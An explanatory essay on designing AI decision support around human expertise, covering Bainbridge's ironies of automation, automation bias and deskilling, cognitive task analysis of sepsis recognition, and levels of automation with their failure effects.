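# Designing AI assistance for human decisions: cognitive engineering, augmented cognition and the protection of expertise

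## What cognitive engineering and augmented cognition are

Cognitive engineering is the design of tools and work around how people perceive, reason and decide. Donald Norman, in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), called it a type of applied cognitive science, an attempt to apply what psychologists know about the mind to building machines. Those machines now include AI systems that give advice. A human-AI team is a person and an AI system whose contributions together produce one decision, such as a radiologist who reads a scan with a program's opinion beside it and then signs the report. The quality of the decision depends on both the program's accuracy and what the radiologist does with its answers.

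Augmented cognition adds sensors that measure brain activity, heartbeat or eye movements. A classifier, a program trained on examples, uses these measurements to detect when a person is overloaded, and the machine adjusts its help accordingly. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the idea to 1980s proposals for shifting tasks between person and computer according to bodily signals. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later ran a programme on it.

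### From cockpits to control rooms

During the Second World War, psychologists began re-examining crashes that others had blamed on pilot error. Pilots of the B-17 bomber sometimes raised the wheels after landing because they confused the landing-gear lever with the wing-flap lever. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that pilots of another aircraft, the C-47, did not make this mistake, and that its two controls were far apart and worked differently. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (The Mobility Forum, 2022) recounts that he attached a small rubber-tired wheel to the B-17's gear lever and a wedge to its flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch, and the confusion almost disappeared.

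For the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones gathered anonymous accounts of 270 such errors in reading cockpit instruments. The most common specific error, 13% of the total, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Pilots at every level of experience made these errors, and Fitts and Jones concluded that better design should be able to remove most of them. The percentages are a poor guide to how often each error happened in the air, because they come from what pilots remembered and chose to tell, but the conclusion about design doesn't depend on them.

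By the 1970s the problem was no longer limited to single levers and dials. Computers ran much of a power station while the operators watched. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Woods and Hollnagel's *Anomaly Response* calls a "fundamental surprise", set off an international effort to find out how teams of operators handle emergencies. The next year, researchers watched operators deal with simulated faults in a full-scale training control room. One operator would walk over to the reactor displays, and the researchers could not work out how he knew to look there. Woods and Hollnagel write that when the researchers asked, the operators gave only vague answers. An engineer who replaced that control room with a tidier one might well have removed whatever cue the operator was using without knowing it existed.

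Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer, saw a general pattern in this. As Flach summarises in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (2017), Rasmussen reasoned that automation moves operators from running a process to supervising it. Sooner or later the automation will meet a situation that its designers did not foresee, and the operators must then diagnose the trouble and improvise. A computer that supports them has to deliver its results at the right step in their reasoning and in a form that fits how they reason, so its designer must predict their strategy. Rasmussen warned that if the prediction is wrong, the operators may end up "worse off with the new support" than without it.

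Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out the programme for this approach in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a 1983 paper that its journal reprinted in 1999. They define a cognitive system as one that adapts, using knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change what it does. A person is such a system. They held that a person together with a machine is one too, and that this combination is the thing to design and test. Hollnagel later observed, in a passage that Flach quotes, that people can read the field's name as systems engineering with some psychology added, or as the engineering of cognitive systems, which is what he and Woods meant. On that reading, a buyer who tests only the software has tested only a component. A more accurate program can still lead to worse decisions if its users cannot tell when it is wrong.

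Norman studied the same interaction between person and machine through everyday objects. Someone running a bath cares about temperature and total flow, but separate taps control the hot and cold water, so the bather has to work out how far to turn each one. Norman called the distance from a person's goal to the action the machine requires the gulf of execution, and the distance from the machine's state back to the person's goal the gulf of evaluation. His own refrigerator had both, because its two controls interacted and had misleading labels, and the effect of a change took 24 hours to appear. A medical program that prints "0.37" when the doctor wants to know whether to order a biopsy leaves a similar gulf of evaluation.

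### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Later work on AI assistance returns most often to the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge develops it step by step over five pages, writing about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft.

A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator then has to watch the machine, take over when it fails, and do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection, and little support has been planned for them. The operator therefore handles mostly rare and difficult cases instead of routine work.

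Those cases call for abilities that only the routine work maintained. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people recall best what they use often. They build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching without practice is a weak substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

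Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment they take over. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. And since a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual but has less.

Bainbridge argued that having the operator watch the system and call an expert when needed does not solve the problem, because the expert also lacks recent practice. Watching is itself difficult. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to write a log does not ensure that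 they pay attention either, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The most serious problem is that the company installs the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

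Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and from experience of industrial plants, not from an experiment of her own. Later evidence has softened her argument in one respect. In an article with Hancock and colleagues, Christopher Wickens cites a 2010 analysis which found that more automation did not necessarily leave people worse at handling its failures. He suggests that clear displays, and training people to expect the unexpected, may explain the better cases. The ironies are therefore a strong tendency that design can work against. In *The Ironies of Human Factors* (2025), Hollnagel and Dekker criticise the attitude that gives rise to the ironies. They write that engineers treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of the usual remedies, such as procedures, training and automation itself, would work without it.

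### Four ways that help can hurt

Bainbridge's operators have several problems at once that need different solutions. The example of satellite navigation in a car is enough to show how they differ.

- **Automation bias** is accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. The device tells the driver to turn into a one-way street, the sign is in plain view, and the driver turns.
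- **Automation complacency** is checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually after a run of good performance. After months of good directions, the driver no longer glances at the road signs.
- **Deskilling** is the loss of a skill that a person once had, through lack of use. A driver who used to cross the city from memory finds that this is no longer possible when the phone battery dies.
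- **Failure to acquire skill** means that a learner never builds the skill because the machine did the practice. Someone who has driven with the device from the first lesson never learned the streets at all. Some authors call this "never-skilling".

Automation bias and complacency are easy to confuse. Complacency is a habit that can continue for years without harm as long as the machine is right, whereas automation bias appears as a particular mistake. Authors do not always distinguish the terms. Wickens, for example, describes complacency as overreliance, which could cover both. "Deskilled" here refers to a person's loss of ability, as in the concern that doctors who use AI to look for growths during colonoscopies may become worse at finding them alone. Bainbridge used the word differently, to describe a job reduced to monitoring and the status that workers lose as a result.

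Deskilling and failure to acquire skill both leave a person unable to do the task without the machine. But a driver who once knew the city can refresh that knowledge instead of starting from nothing, as someone who never learned it must. Neither problem shows up while the device is working, so a test of unaided performance (how well a person does the task with the AI off) should accompany any test of the person and AI together.

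### Better than the person, or better than both

Suppose that a person working alone gets 76% of cases right, the AI alone gets 80%, and the two together get 78%. The team does better than the person alone, and that is augmentation. It does worse than the AI alone, so it falls short of complementarity, which requires the team to beat both:

- augmentation: team accuracy > person's accuracy (78 > 76, so yes)
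- complementarity: team accuracy > the higher of the person's and the AI's (78 > 80, so no)

A company could truthfully advertise this product as making its staff more accurate, but it would get more correct answers by using the AI alone. Tossing a coin in each case to choose between the person's answer and the AI's would also be expected to give 78% accuracy, so the interaction between them has added nothing here.

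A larger gain was possible. If the person and the AI err independently, both are wrong in 0.24 × 0.20, or 4.8%, of cases, so a referee who always knew which of them to believe would score 95.2%. Real errors tend to overlap, since a blurred image is hard for everybody, and that lowers the ceiling. However, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes, a team need not pick one of two answers. When there are several options, the person and the AI can discuss the case and settle on one that neither proposed at the start.

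Some experiments have found complementarity, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call "synergy", where the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. Others have not. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, their 2024 paper, describes an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The researchers hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at sensing when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find that teams using generative AI do better on average than people alone but worse than the better of person and AI.

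Augmentation is still the sensible goal for some work, such as work that Vaccaro and colleagues say cannot be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Bittel (2026), in *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, cites a study of nearly 1.2 million mammograms in which a radiologist paired with AI had a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) 2.6 percentage points higher than a radiologist alone. That gain is worth having in a national screening programme, but claiming complementarity also requires the AI's own score, which this comparison leaves out.

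### What is different about present AI

An autopilot or an alarm does one job and produces a movement, a reading or a warning. A present-day AI assistant gives a conclusion and an argument for it in fluent language, and the same assistant will do this for questions about a contract, a rash or a budget.

The fluency matters because it can hide errors, and Bainbridge argued that machines should fail obviously. Even in 1983 they often did not, since an automatic controller could hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault was beyond control. A wrong answer in good prose is even harder to notice, because it is as grammatical and seems as well reasoned as a right one. Bainbridge also remarked that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent". She speculated, based on research suggesting that people remember better what they have worked to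 understand, that operators might learn less about the plant from a display so clear that they don't have to think about it. This concern applies more strongly to an assistant that supplies the reasoning along with the facts.

It is harder to organise practice for people's skills when an assistant helps with many kinds of task. A plant operator had to stay in practice on one process, and the company could build a simulator of it. An office worker with a general assistant may be practising a dozen skills a little less each month, and probably nobody has listed them.

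Machines that are more accurate than their users are not new, since the plant controller was installed for that reason, but the kind of work has changed. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in *AutoAnalysis*, generative AI alone beat people alone on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on creation tasks such as writing. Bainbridge's problem of the operator who must check a better decision-maker now applies to people whose profession is judgement. When the 76% person and the 80% AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. It is more often the AI; if their errors are independent, the person is right in about 44% of disagreements. Overruling the AI in every disagreement lowers accuracy to 76%, and never overruling it leaves accuracy at 80%. To raise accuracy above 80%, the person has to know in which disagreements the AI is wrong.

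## Analysing how experts decide before adding AI

A clinician who is right to overrule an AI must be using information that the AI lacks or has weighed badly, such as the colour of a patient's skin. So before anyone builds or buys a system to help with a decision, someone has to find out how people make that decision, including what they notice and in what order, what they do about it, and where they go wrong.

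When a hospital ward wants an AI warning for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs and which can kill within hours, the diagnosis is only one part of the process the AI could support. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians who deal with sepsis daily. The clinicians said they form hypotheses from the vital signs, order tests, revise the hypotheses as results arrive, and then choose whether to treat, gather more information or wait. An AI could help at any of these steps, but help designed for one may be useless at another.

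### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for identifying the knowledge and reasoning behind skilled work and recording them in a form others can use. It is well established in health care. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) found 80 studies of clinicians' decisions from 13 countries.

Klein and MacGregor (1988) set out the usual sequence in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. The analyst learns the basics of the work from manuals and from the people who do it, chooses experts, interviews them, and organises what they said. If the result has gaps or contradictions, the analyst revises it. Choosing experts is hard because rank and years of service are poor guides to skill, and the best people may be too busy to take part or may dislike talking about their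 work. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), nurses in the expert group needed at least five years in a neonatal intensive care unit and a nomination from their managers.

### The critical decision method

The critical decision method, the best-known of these interviews, came out of research on fire commanders by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. They found that commanders rarely compared options. A commander recognised a fire as a familiar type, thought of the usual response, checked it if there was time, and considered another only if the first would not work. Someone who decides like this has little to say when asked for the pros and cons of each option, so the interview starts from a real incident and works through it several times.

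**Choosing an incident.** Klein and MacGregor look for a recent event, usually from the past three months, in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. They also look for errors. Militello interviewed nurses who cared for premature babies at risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease whose early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature gut. Each nurse was asked for a case in which they correctly suspected the disease, then one in which they wrongly suspected it, and one in which they missed it. The sepsis ward should collect all three kinds of case as well, because successes alone would show what sepsis looks like when somebody catches it but would reveal nothing about false alarms.

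**Building the timeline.** The expert tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible, and the interviewer then goes back over it to fix the order and timing of events. In an invented example, a ward nurse recalls a man who was in his second day of recovery from bowel surgery. At 14:00 his observations were normal. At 15:30 the nurse noticed that he had left his lunch and was answering in single words. A new set of observations showed faster breathing, and at 15:50 the nurse called a doctor, who took blood and started antibiotics at 16:45. The laboratory results came back at 17:30. This timeline already shows that the AI's warning must not depend on laboratory results, because they arrived after treatment had started.

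**Probing for cues and goals.** The interviewer next looks for each moment when the expert's understanding of the situation changed, and asks what the expert saw or heard, expected to happen next, was trying to achieve, and wanted to know but didn't. Klein and MacGregor distinguish an elaboration, in which the goals become more specific, from a shift, in which new goals replace the old ones. The example has a shift at 15:30, when the nurse's goal changed from helping a man recover from surgery to finding out why he was getting worse.

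A decision point is any moment when somebody could have acted differently, even if the expert considered only one action. A nurse may say that calling the doctor was the only thing to do, but the interviewer can still ask what another nurse might have done, or what would have happened if everyone had waited for the next round of observations.

Klein and MacGregor asked fire officers how a less experienced officer might have behaved differently, and where mistakes were most likely. On the ward, a newcomer might have relied on the normal readings from 14:00 and blamed the man's quietness on painkillers.

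The analyst then compares incidents. Militello split the nurses' stories into 117 segments, starting a new one whenever the nurse's assessment changed, and counted how often each cue appeared at each level of concern. A swelling abdomen came up in 29% of segments at the lowest level and 45% at the next. The nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late ones, whereas the nurses used them in sequence. One or two early bowel signs made them watch for more. Two or more, together with signs of infection, usually made them call a doctor or the nurse in charge, and any late sign meant the baby needed immediate attention. A designer could build a graded warning directly from these rules.

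Militello also compared 14 highly experienced nurses with five less experienced ones and was surprised to find few differences. The less experienced nurses had all worked in nursing for at least two years, which may have been enough to learn the strategies. A ward that wants to know what newcomers miss should interview real newcomers, because experts may guess wrong about them.

The critical decision method focuses on difficult incidents. This is a weakness when planning AI assistance, because a sepsis warning, for example, will run all day on patients who mostly don't have sepsis. Researchers have adapted the method or combined it with others to cover ordinary work. *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia* used a "routine" critical decision method, in which the doctor describes a recent, typical case. *Designing for implementation*, a 2026 study of hospital trauma care, paired the standard method with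 applied cognitive task analysis, in which the interviewer breaks a routine task into parts and asks what an expert needs to know for each.

### From interviews to requirements

Klein and MacGregor suggest four criteria for deciding which part of a task to support: how much it matters to the outcome, whether people have enough time for it, whether they do it badly, and whether the technology can do it. There may be no part that qualifies. They gave one sponsor who was considering an expert system some short case studies of how data analysts worked. After reading them, the sponsor understood the work better and abandoned the project.

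A first version for the sepsis ward might look like the table below, which staff should then correct. It draws on the clinicians in Zhang's study and on *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts* (Nemeckova, Conner and Steven, 2026), an interview study of 26 nurses at two hospitals in England. The remaining details come from the invented patient's case.

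| Decision | Cues | Typical error | What AI could supply | What only the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this patient getting worse? | Changes in breathing, pulse, blood pressure and alertness | Treating one normal set of readings as reassurance | Trends against the patient's own earlier readings | He is quieter than this morning and looks different |
| Is it infection or something else? | Temperature, urine output, recent surgery, medicines | Explaining every sign by the operation | A reminder that sepsis is possible, with the relevant history | The state of the wound; what the family says is normal for him |
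| Which tests are worth ordering now? | Missing or old results | Ordering by habit, or waiting for a slow result | A ranking of missing tests by how much each would reduce uncertainty | Whether he can tolerate another procedure |
| Treat, call for help or wait? | Test results, response to fluids | Waiting for certainty | A forecast for the next few hours, with its uncertainty | How he responds at the bedside |

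The last column matters for the human-AI team because it lists the cases in which a clinician might have good reason to disagree with the AI. It also shows what developers would need staff to record for the AI to take it into account.

### Cognitive work analysis

Interviews about past incidents cover only what has already happened, but Jens Rasmussen wanted displays that would also help in situations nobody had foreseen. He proposed mapping what the work demands and allows, regardless of who does it, an approach the engineer Kim Vicente developed further. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) lists the parts of such an analysis: the work domain, the organisation, the control tasks, the possible strategies and the abilities of the people involved.

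The map of the work domain is called an abstraction hierarchy. It describes the same system at five levels, and for the ward they might be:

- **Purpose:** patients recover, and staff catch deterioration in time.
- **Balances and priorities:** the oxygen that reaches the tissues against the oxygen they need; the benefit of early antibiotics against the harm of unnecessary ones.
- **General functions:** circulation, breathing, defence against infection, observation of patients.
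- **Physical functions:** what the heart, lungs, kidneys, drip and monitor can each do.
- **Physical form:** the colour of the skin, the position of the drip, the distance from the bed to the nurses' station.

Each level of the hierarchy explains why the level below it matters and how the level above it is achieved. Blood pressure, for example, matters because it supports circulation, which delivers oxygen. A nurse can still use these links to reason about a patient unlike any in the training data.

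The decision ladder sets out the steps of a decision. The steps up one side are noticing that something needs attention, gathering information, working out the patient's state and, at the top, weighing goals. The steps down the other side are choosing a task, planning it and carrying it out. Experts take shortcuts from one side to the other. The nurse at 15:30 went almost directly from "he isn't himself" to "call the doctor", while a student might have gone through every step. The analyst notes what information is available at each step and who uses it, because the hospital will need these details when it decides on the degree of automation.

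Rasmussen also distinguished three ways people control what they do. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and needs little conscious thought, as when an experienced nurse puts in a drip. Rule-based behaviour matches a familiar sign to a stored response. One of Nemeckova's nurses described a protocol to treat or investigate for sepsis when a patient has two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how things work when no rule fits. For example, a nurse gives fluids, sees that the patient's pulse stays high and asks what else could be causing it.

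Nemeckova and colleagues grouped what nurses told them in interviews into four categories of their own, ranging from following a protocol to stabilising a patient in an emergency before there was time to analyse anything. Many nurses described more than one approach, and their approaches did not become steadily more complex with years in the job. Only five of the 26 nurses worked in ward-based care, and 16 worked in critical care, so the mixture might be different on a general ward. A general ward will probably still need an AI that supports more than one way of working, because a checklist helps with the two-out-of-three rule but adds little when the signs conflict.

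### Turning the analysis into a display

Ecological interface design, which Rasmussen and Vicente proposed, uses both parts of the analysis. As *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* explains, the abstraction hierarchy determines which information should appear, and the skill, rule and knowledge levels determine how to present it. The design aims to make important relationships visible so that people don't have to calculate them.

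Suppose a ward patient's pulse rises from 80 to 108 while the upper blood pressure reading falls from 120 to 102. Neither new number is alarming by itself, but the pulse divided by the pressure has risen from 0.67 to 1.06, which suggests that the heart is working harder to maintain the circulation. A conventional monitor shows the two numbers separately, while an ecological display could plot one against the other and shade the patient's normal region, so that the nurse sees the point drift out of it. The nurse could respond to the drift as a familiar sign or use the plot to reason about the cause.

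Such displays do not always help. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment by Jungk and colleagues in which people using an ecological display alongside a conventional patient monitor did worse than a control group using the monitor alone. Everyone in the control group recognised a case of blood loss, but three people with the ecological display did not. Eye-tracking showed that the new display was the main source of information almost half the time, and eight participants never used the conventional monitor when they had the new display.

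Three failures are not many, and participants may have been more used to the ordinary monitor. But the result is a good reason to test a display before trusting the theory behind it. Jungk's team interviewed anaesthetists and redesigned the screen, removing the temperature and fluid information that participants had hardly looked at. Clinicians treating sepsis would probably need both, so a display that suits one decision can be wrong for another. The driving-warning paper cites a more favourable experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which an ecological display improved drivers' accuracy and confidence compared with a traditional one.

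### What the analysis costs and how far to trust it

Militello's interviews with 19 nurses lasted an hour and a half to two hours each, or roughly 29 to 38 hours in total, before transcription and coding. A smaller study can still be useful. Zhang's six interviews averaged 35 minutes, about three and a half hours in total, and revealed most of what was wrong with the hospital's existing sepsis warning. However, people can identify faults more easily in a tool they already have than in a future one. A full cognitive work analysis is likely to take longer than either study, since the analyst has to study the equipment, the physiology and the organisation as well as the people. A ward with little time could do a few incident interviews and draw a decision ladder for sepsis only.

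Analysts can also disagree about what an interview contains. To check this, two of Militello's raters independently coded the same 24 segments. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters agree on 75% of items and would agree on 50% by luck, kappa is 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Militello's raters reached 0.81 for cues and 0.82 for the nurse's level of concern, but only 0.50 for what the nurse did. A designer could therefore be fairly confident about what made nurses worry, but less confident about how they responded. Even the high figures overstate the reliability of the whole process, because both raters read the same transcripts. Two interviewers might have asked different follow-up questions and heard different stories.

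A more basic difficulty is that experts can't describe everything they use. Klein and MacGregor found it especially hard to elicit the cues behind decisions that people make by recognition. One of Nemeckova's nurses said "it's hard to explain in terms of just looking at the patient". The systematic review *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* extracted 37 signs behind nurses' worry and grouped them into ten indicators, but one of these is knowing without a rationale. In seven of the studies it covers, nurses were worried before the vital signs got worse. People remember the worries that came true, so we can't infer from this how often a worried nurse is right.

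Designers can make use of a judgement that nobody can explain. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that hospital early warning systems often include nurse worry as a reason to call for help when other signs don't indicate a problem. The ward's AI could let a nurse record worry and treat it as evidence. Over time, the hospital could measure how informative that evidence is.

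### How a skipped analysis shows later

The clinicians in Zhang's study already had an AI sepsis warning in their hospital's electronic records, which raised an alert when a patient's calculated risk score passed a threshold. An emergency physician said that anyone who relied on it would usually be three to four hours behind. Much of the data the model needed did not exist or had not been entered when clinicians first met a patient. Sometimes the alert arrived after a doctor had diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics, but hospital policy still required staff to respond to it. A timeline of a few past cases would have revealed the delay before the hospital switched the system on. A test on stored records might have missed it, because an alert that arrives after treatment has begun can still count as a correct prediction.

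The clinicians also wanted to know which tests to order and what to do next, but the alerts gave them a score for the final diagnosis. One physician doubted that a risk of 10% or 90% would change the decision, but would have welcomed a prompt to consider sepsis. False alarms and missing explanations made matters worse, and all six clinicians ended up ignoring the module. Better accuracy would have resolved only some of these complaints.

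Zhang and colleagues used the interviews to design a replacement, SepsisLab, that helps at earlier steps. It forecasts the patient's risk over the next four hours and shows the forecast's uncertainty. It also lists the five missing laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most, and clinicians can see how a possible result would change the forecast before they order the test. Six clinicians who tried a prototype liked it and considered it more of a collaborator. Their response supports the decision to help at earlier steps, but a small trial of a prototype cannot establish that patients would get treatment sooner.

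### Use with language models in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals and researchers still use the older methods for their original purposes. For example, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues interviewed people about how they recognise sepsis in adults and turned the results into simulation scenarios for nursing students (*Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, 2026). Work on language models has mostly used the methods to collect expertise for a model. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a system that preserves the knowledge of energy-sector experts through think-aloud sessions and interviews adapted from cognitive task analysis. *BC Protocol* (2026) replaces the single interview with a structured dialogue between two experts because it aims to produce natural-language examples of reasoning for training models, rather than the if-then rules that the classical methods produced.

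Fewer people have analysed the work an assistant will join. The study of children's conversational agents used cognitive work analysis to do this. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that cognitive task analysis could help an AI teammate understand a workflow and recognise problems in it, but adds that researchers have not explored such uses well.

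A language model can also conduct the interview, which would cut the cost considerably. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports a study in which a model interviewed 46 adults for an hour each, asking ten core questions and several follow-ups. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. The interviews revealed general dispositions relevant to the dilemmas, but not the policies people used to decide them. Because the interviews covered broad psychological topics instead of specific incidents, they did not test the critical decision method. The results do suggest that a chatbot that asks nurses about their general approach to sepsis will learn little about whom they would call at 15:50.

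Designers could also skip the interview and have a model study what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They had GPT-4o write out the steps behind expert tutors' replies to pupils who had made a mistake, giving it the conversations and both expert and novice replies. About 90 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then used this guidance to answer pupils. A similar number used three steps that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. Novices who used GPT-4o's guidance scored closer to the experts than those who used the guidance from interviews.

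The comparison was with one short set of steps, so it doesn't show that a model would beat a thorough task analysis. Tutoring by text is also an unusually favourable case, because the transcript contains nearly everything the tutor saw and did. A hospital record contains much less. If the nurse never wrote down that the man had left his lunch and was answering in single words, the record available to a model would show a call to the doctor at 15:50 but not what first prompted it.

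## Dividing the work between person and machine

Knowing how a ward's staff recognise sepsis does not settle which parts of that work an AI should do. The best-known attempt at a general answer is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Ten psychologists planning research for American air traffic control compared what people did better with what machines did better.

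| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a principle | Doing many things at once |
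| Exercising judgement | |

The psychologists restricted the list to "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build. Much of the left-hand column is now out of date, because programs can recognise tumours in images and language models can recall relevant facts from a vast amount of information. A buyer today has to compare the person and the AI on the actual task.

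Other advice in the same chapter has lasted better. Like Bainbridge later, Fitts and colleagues doubted that people could monitor machines well. They wanted operators to have active work, and they wanted machines to check people where safety was at stake. A prescribing program does this when it stops a doctor from ordering penicillin for a patient with a known penicillin allergy. The chapter also recommends that whoever has the best information should decide. A nurse can see that a patient looks different from that morning, and this is a good reason to let the nurse call a doctor even when the AI's risk score is low.

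Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the method of comparing strengths (the acronym is short for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automating one part of a job changes the rest, because people have to adapt their skills and routines. Suppose an AI writes a patient's discharge summary. The doctor saves time, but writing the summary was also when the doctor reviewed the patient's stay and noticed that nobody had followed up a blood test. Checking a fluent summary is a different task, and the doctor may not notice the missed follow-up. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

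The hospital must still decide whether the AI writes the summary, but the designer now has to describe the doctor's new job as carefully as the AI's. Comparing the strengths of people and machines is also difficult in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 1985 judgement that the data needed to predict human performance in a new design did not exist and probably never would. They think this has proved right. For a single decision, a hospital can collect its own data by testing its own staff on its own cases.

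### Stages and levels

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can do all, some or none of the work at each stage. They agree with Dekker and Woods that automation changes what people do, but they think designers can weigh those changes when choosing what to automate.

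The table below takes one decision, whether to give a ward patient antibiotics now, and increases the degree of automation from top to bottom.

| Last stage the AI helps with | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything |
| Acquiring information | Collects readings and highlights changes | Works out what they mean, decides and acts |
| Analysing it | Estimates the risk of sepsis | Decides what to do about the risk |
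| Selecting a decision | Lists the options | Weighs them and chooses |
| Selecting a decision | Recommends antibiotics | Accepts or rejects the advice |
| Carrying it out | Prepares the order and sends it if a doctor approves | Approves or refuses |
| Carrying it out | Sends the order unless a doctor cancels it within ten minutes | Notices a wrong order in time |
| Carrying it out | Sends the order and tells the doctor afterwards | Finds and corrects mistakes |

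Requiring a doctor's approval and acting unless the doctor cancels are very similar in software, but if a busy doctor does nothing, the patient gets an antibiotic only under the second design.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that many tools intended to support a decision actually automate both the analysis and the choice of an option. The user starts from the machine's answer and works backwards to judge whether it makes sense. To keep people thinking, they suggest tools that present evidence for and against each possibility, or that only ask questions. They accept high automation where the stakes are low or time is short. Their paper presents an argument and does not test it with an experiment.

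Some experimental evidence supports leaving the last step to a person. In the partial automation condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified a target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots made larger tracking errors when they did everything by hand than with partial or full automation, but they responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full.

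The levels work best for one decision at a time. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report on airlines that built their policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off separately, so a cockpit has no single level. A hospital ward doesn't either. Some systems also change level with the user's workload.

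### When the automation fails

More automation tends to improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it against its critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

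The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings matched, and −1 means they were reversed. More automation tended to go with better performance while the automation worked (an average score of 0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

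The contrast was sharpest when experiments compared a machine that only supplied or analysed information with one that also helped select the action. The two scores were 0.68 and −0.90. Six experiments made this comparison, but only two measured how people managed by hand after a breakdown. The −0.90 is therefore weak evidence for a general rule, although it does suggest that designers should be most careful when a machine helps select the action.

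One of the 18 experiments is the standard demonstration of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been supervising a machine struggle to take over from it. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make car-navigation decisions with a rule-based program whose role ranged from none to making every decision. When the program failed, people who had worked with more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels of automation as a compromise. The later meta-analysis found no level of automation below which these effects disappeared.

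In his article with Hancock and colleagues, Wickens attributes the problem to complacency and the generation effect. The generation effect means that people remember actions they thought of themselves better than actions someone or something else proposed. A doctor who merely approved an antibiotic may find it harder to recall the reasons for it when the patient fails to improve.

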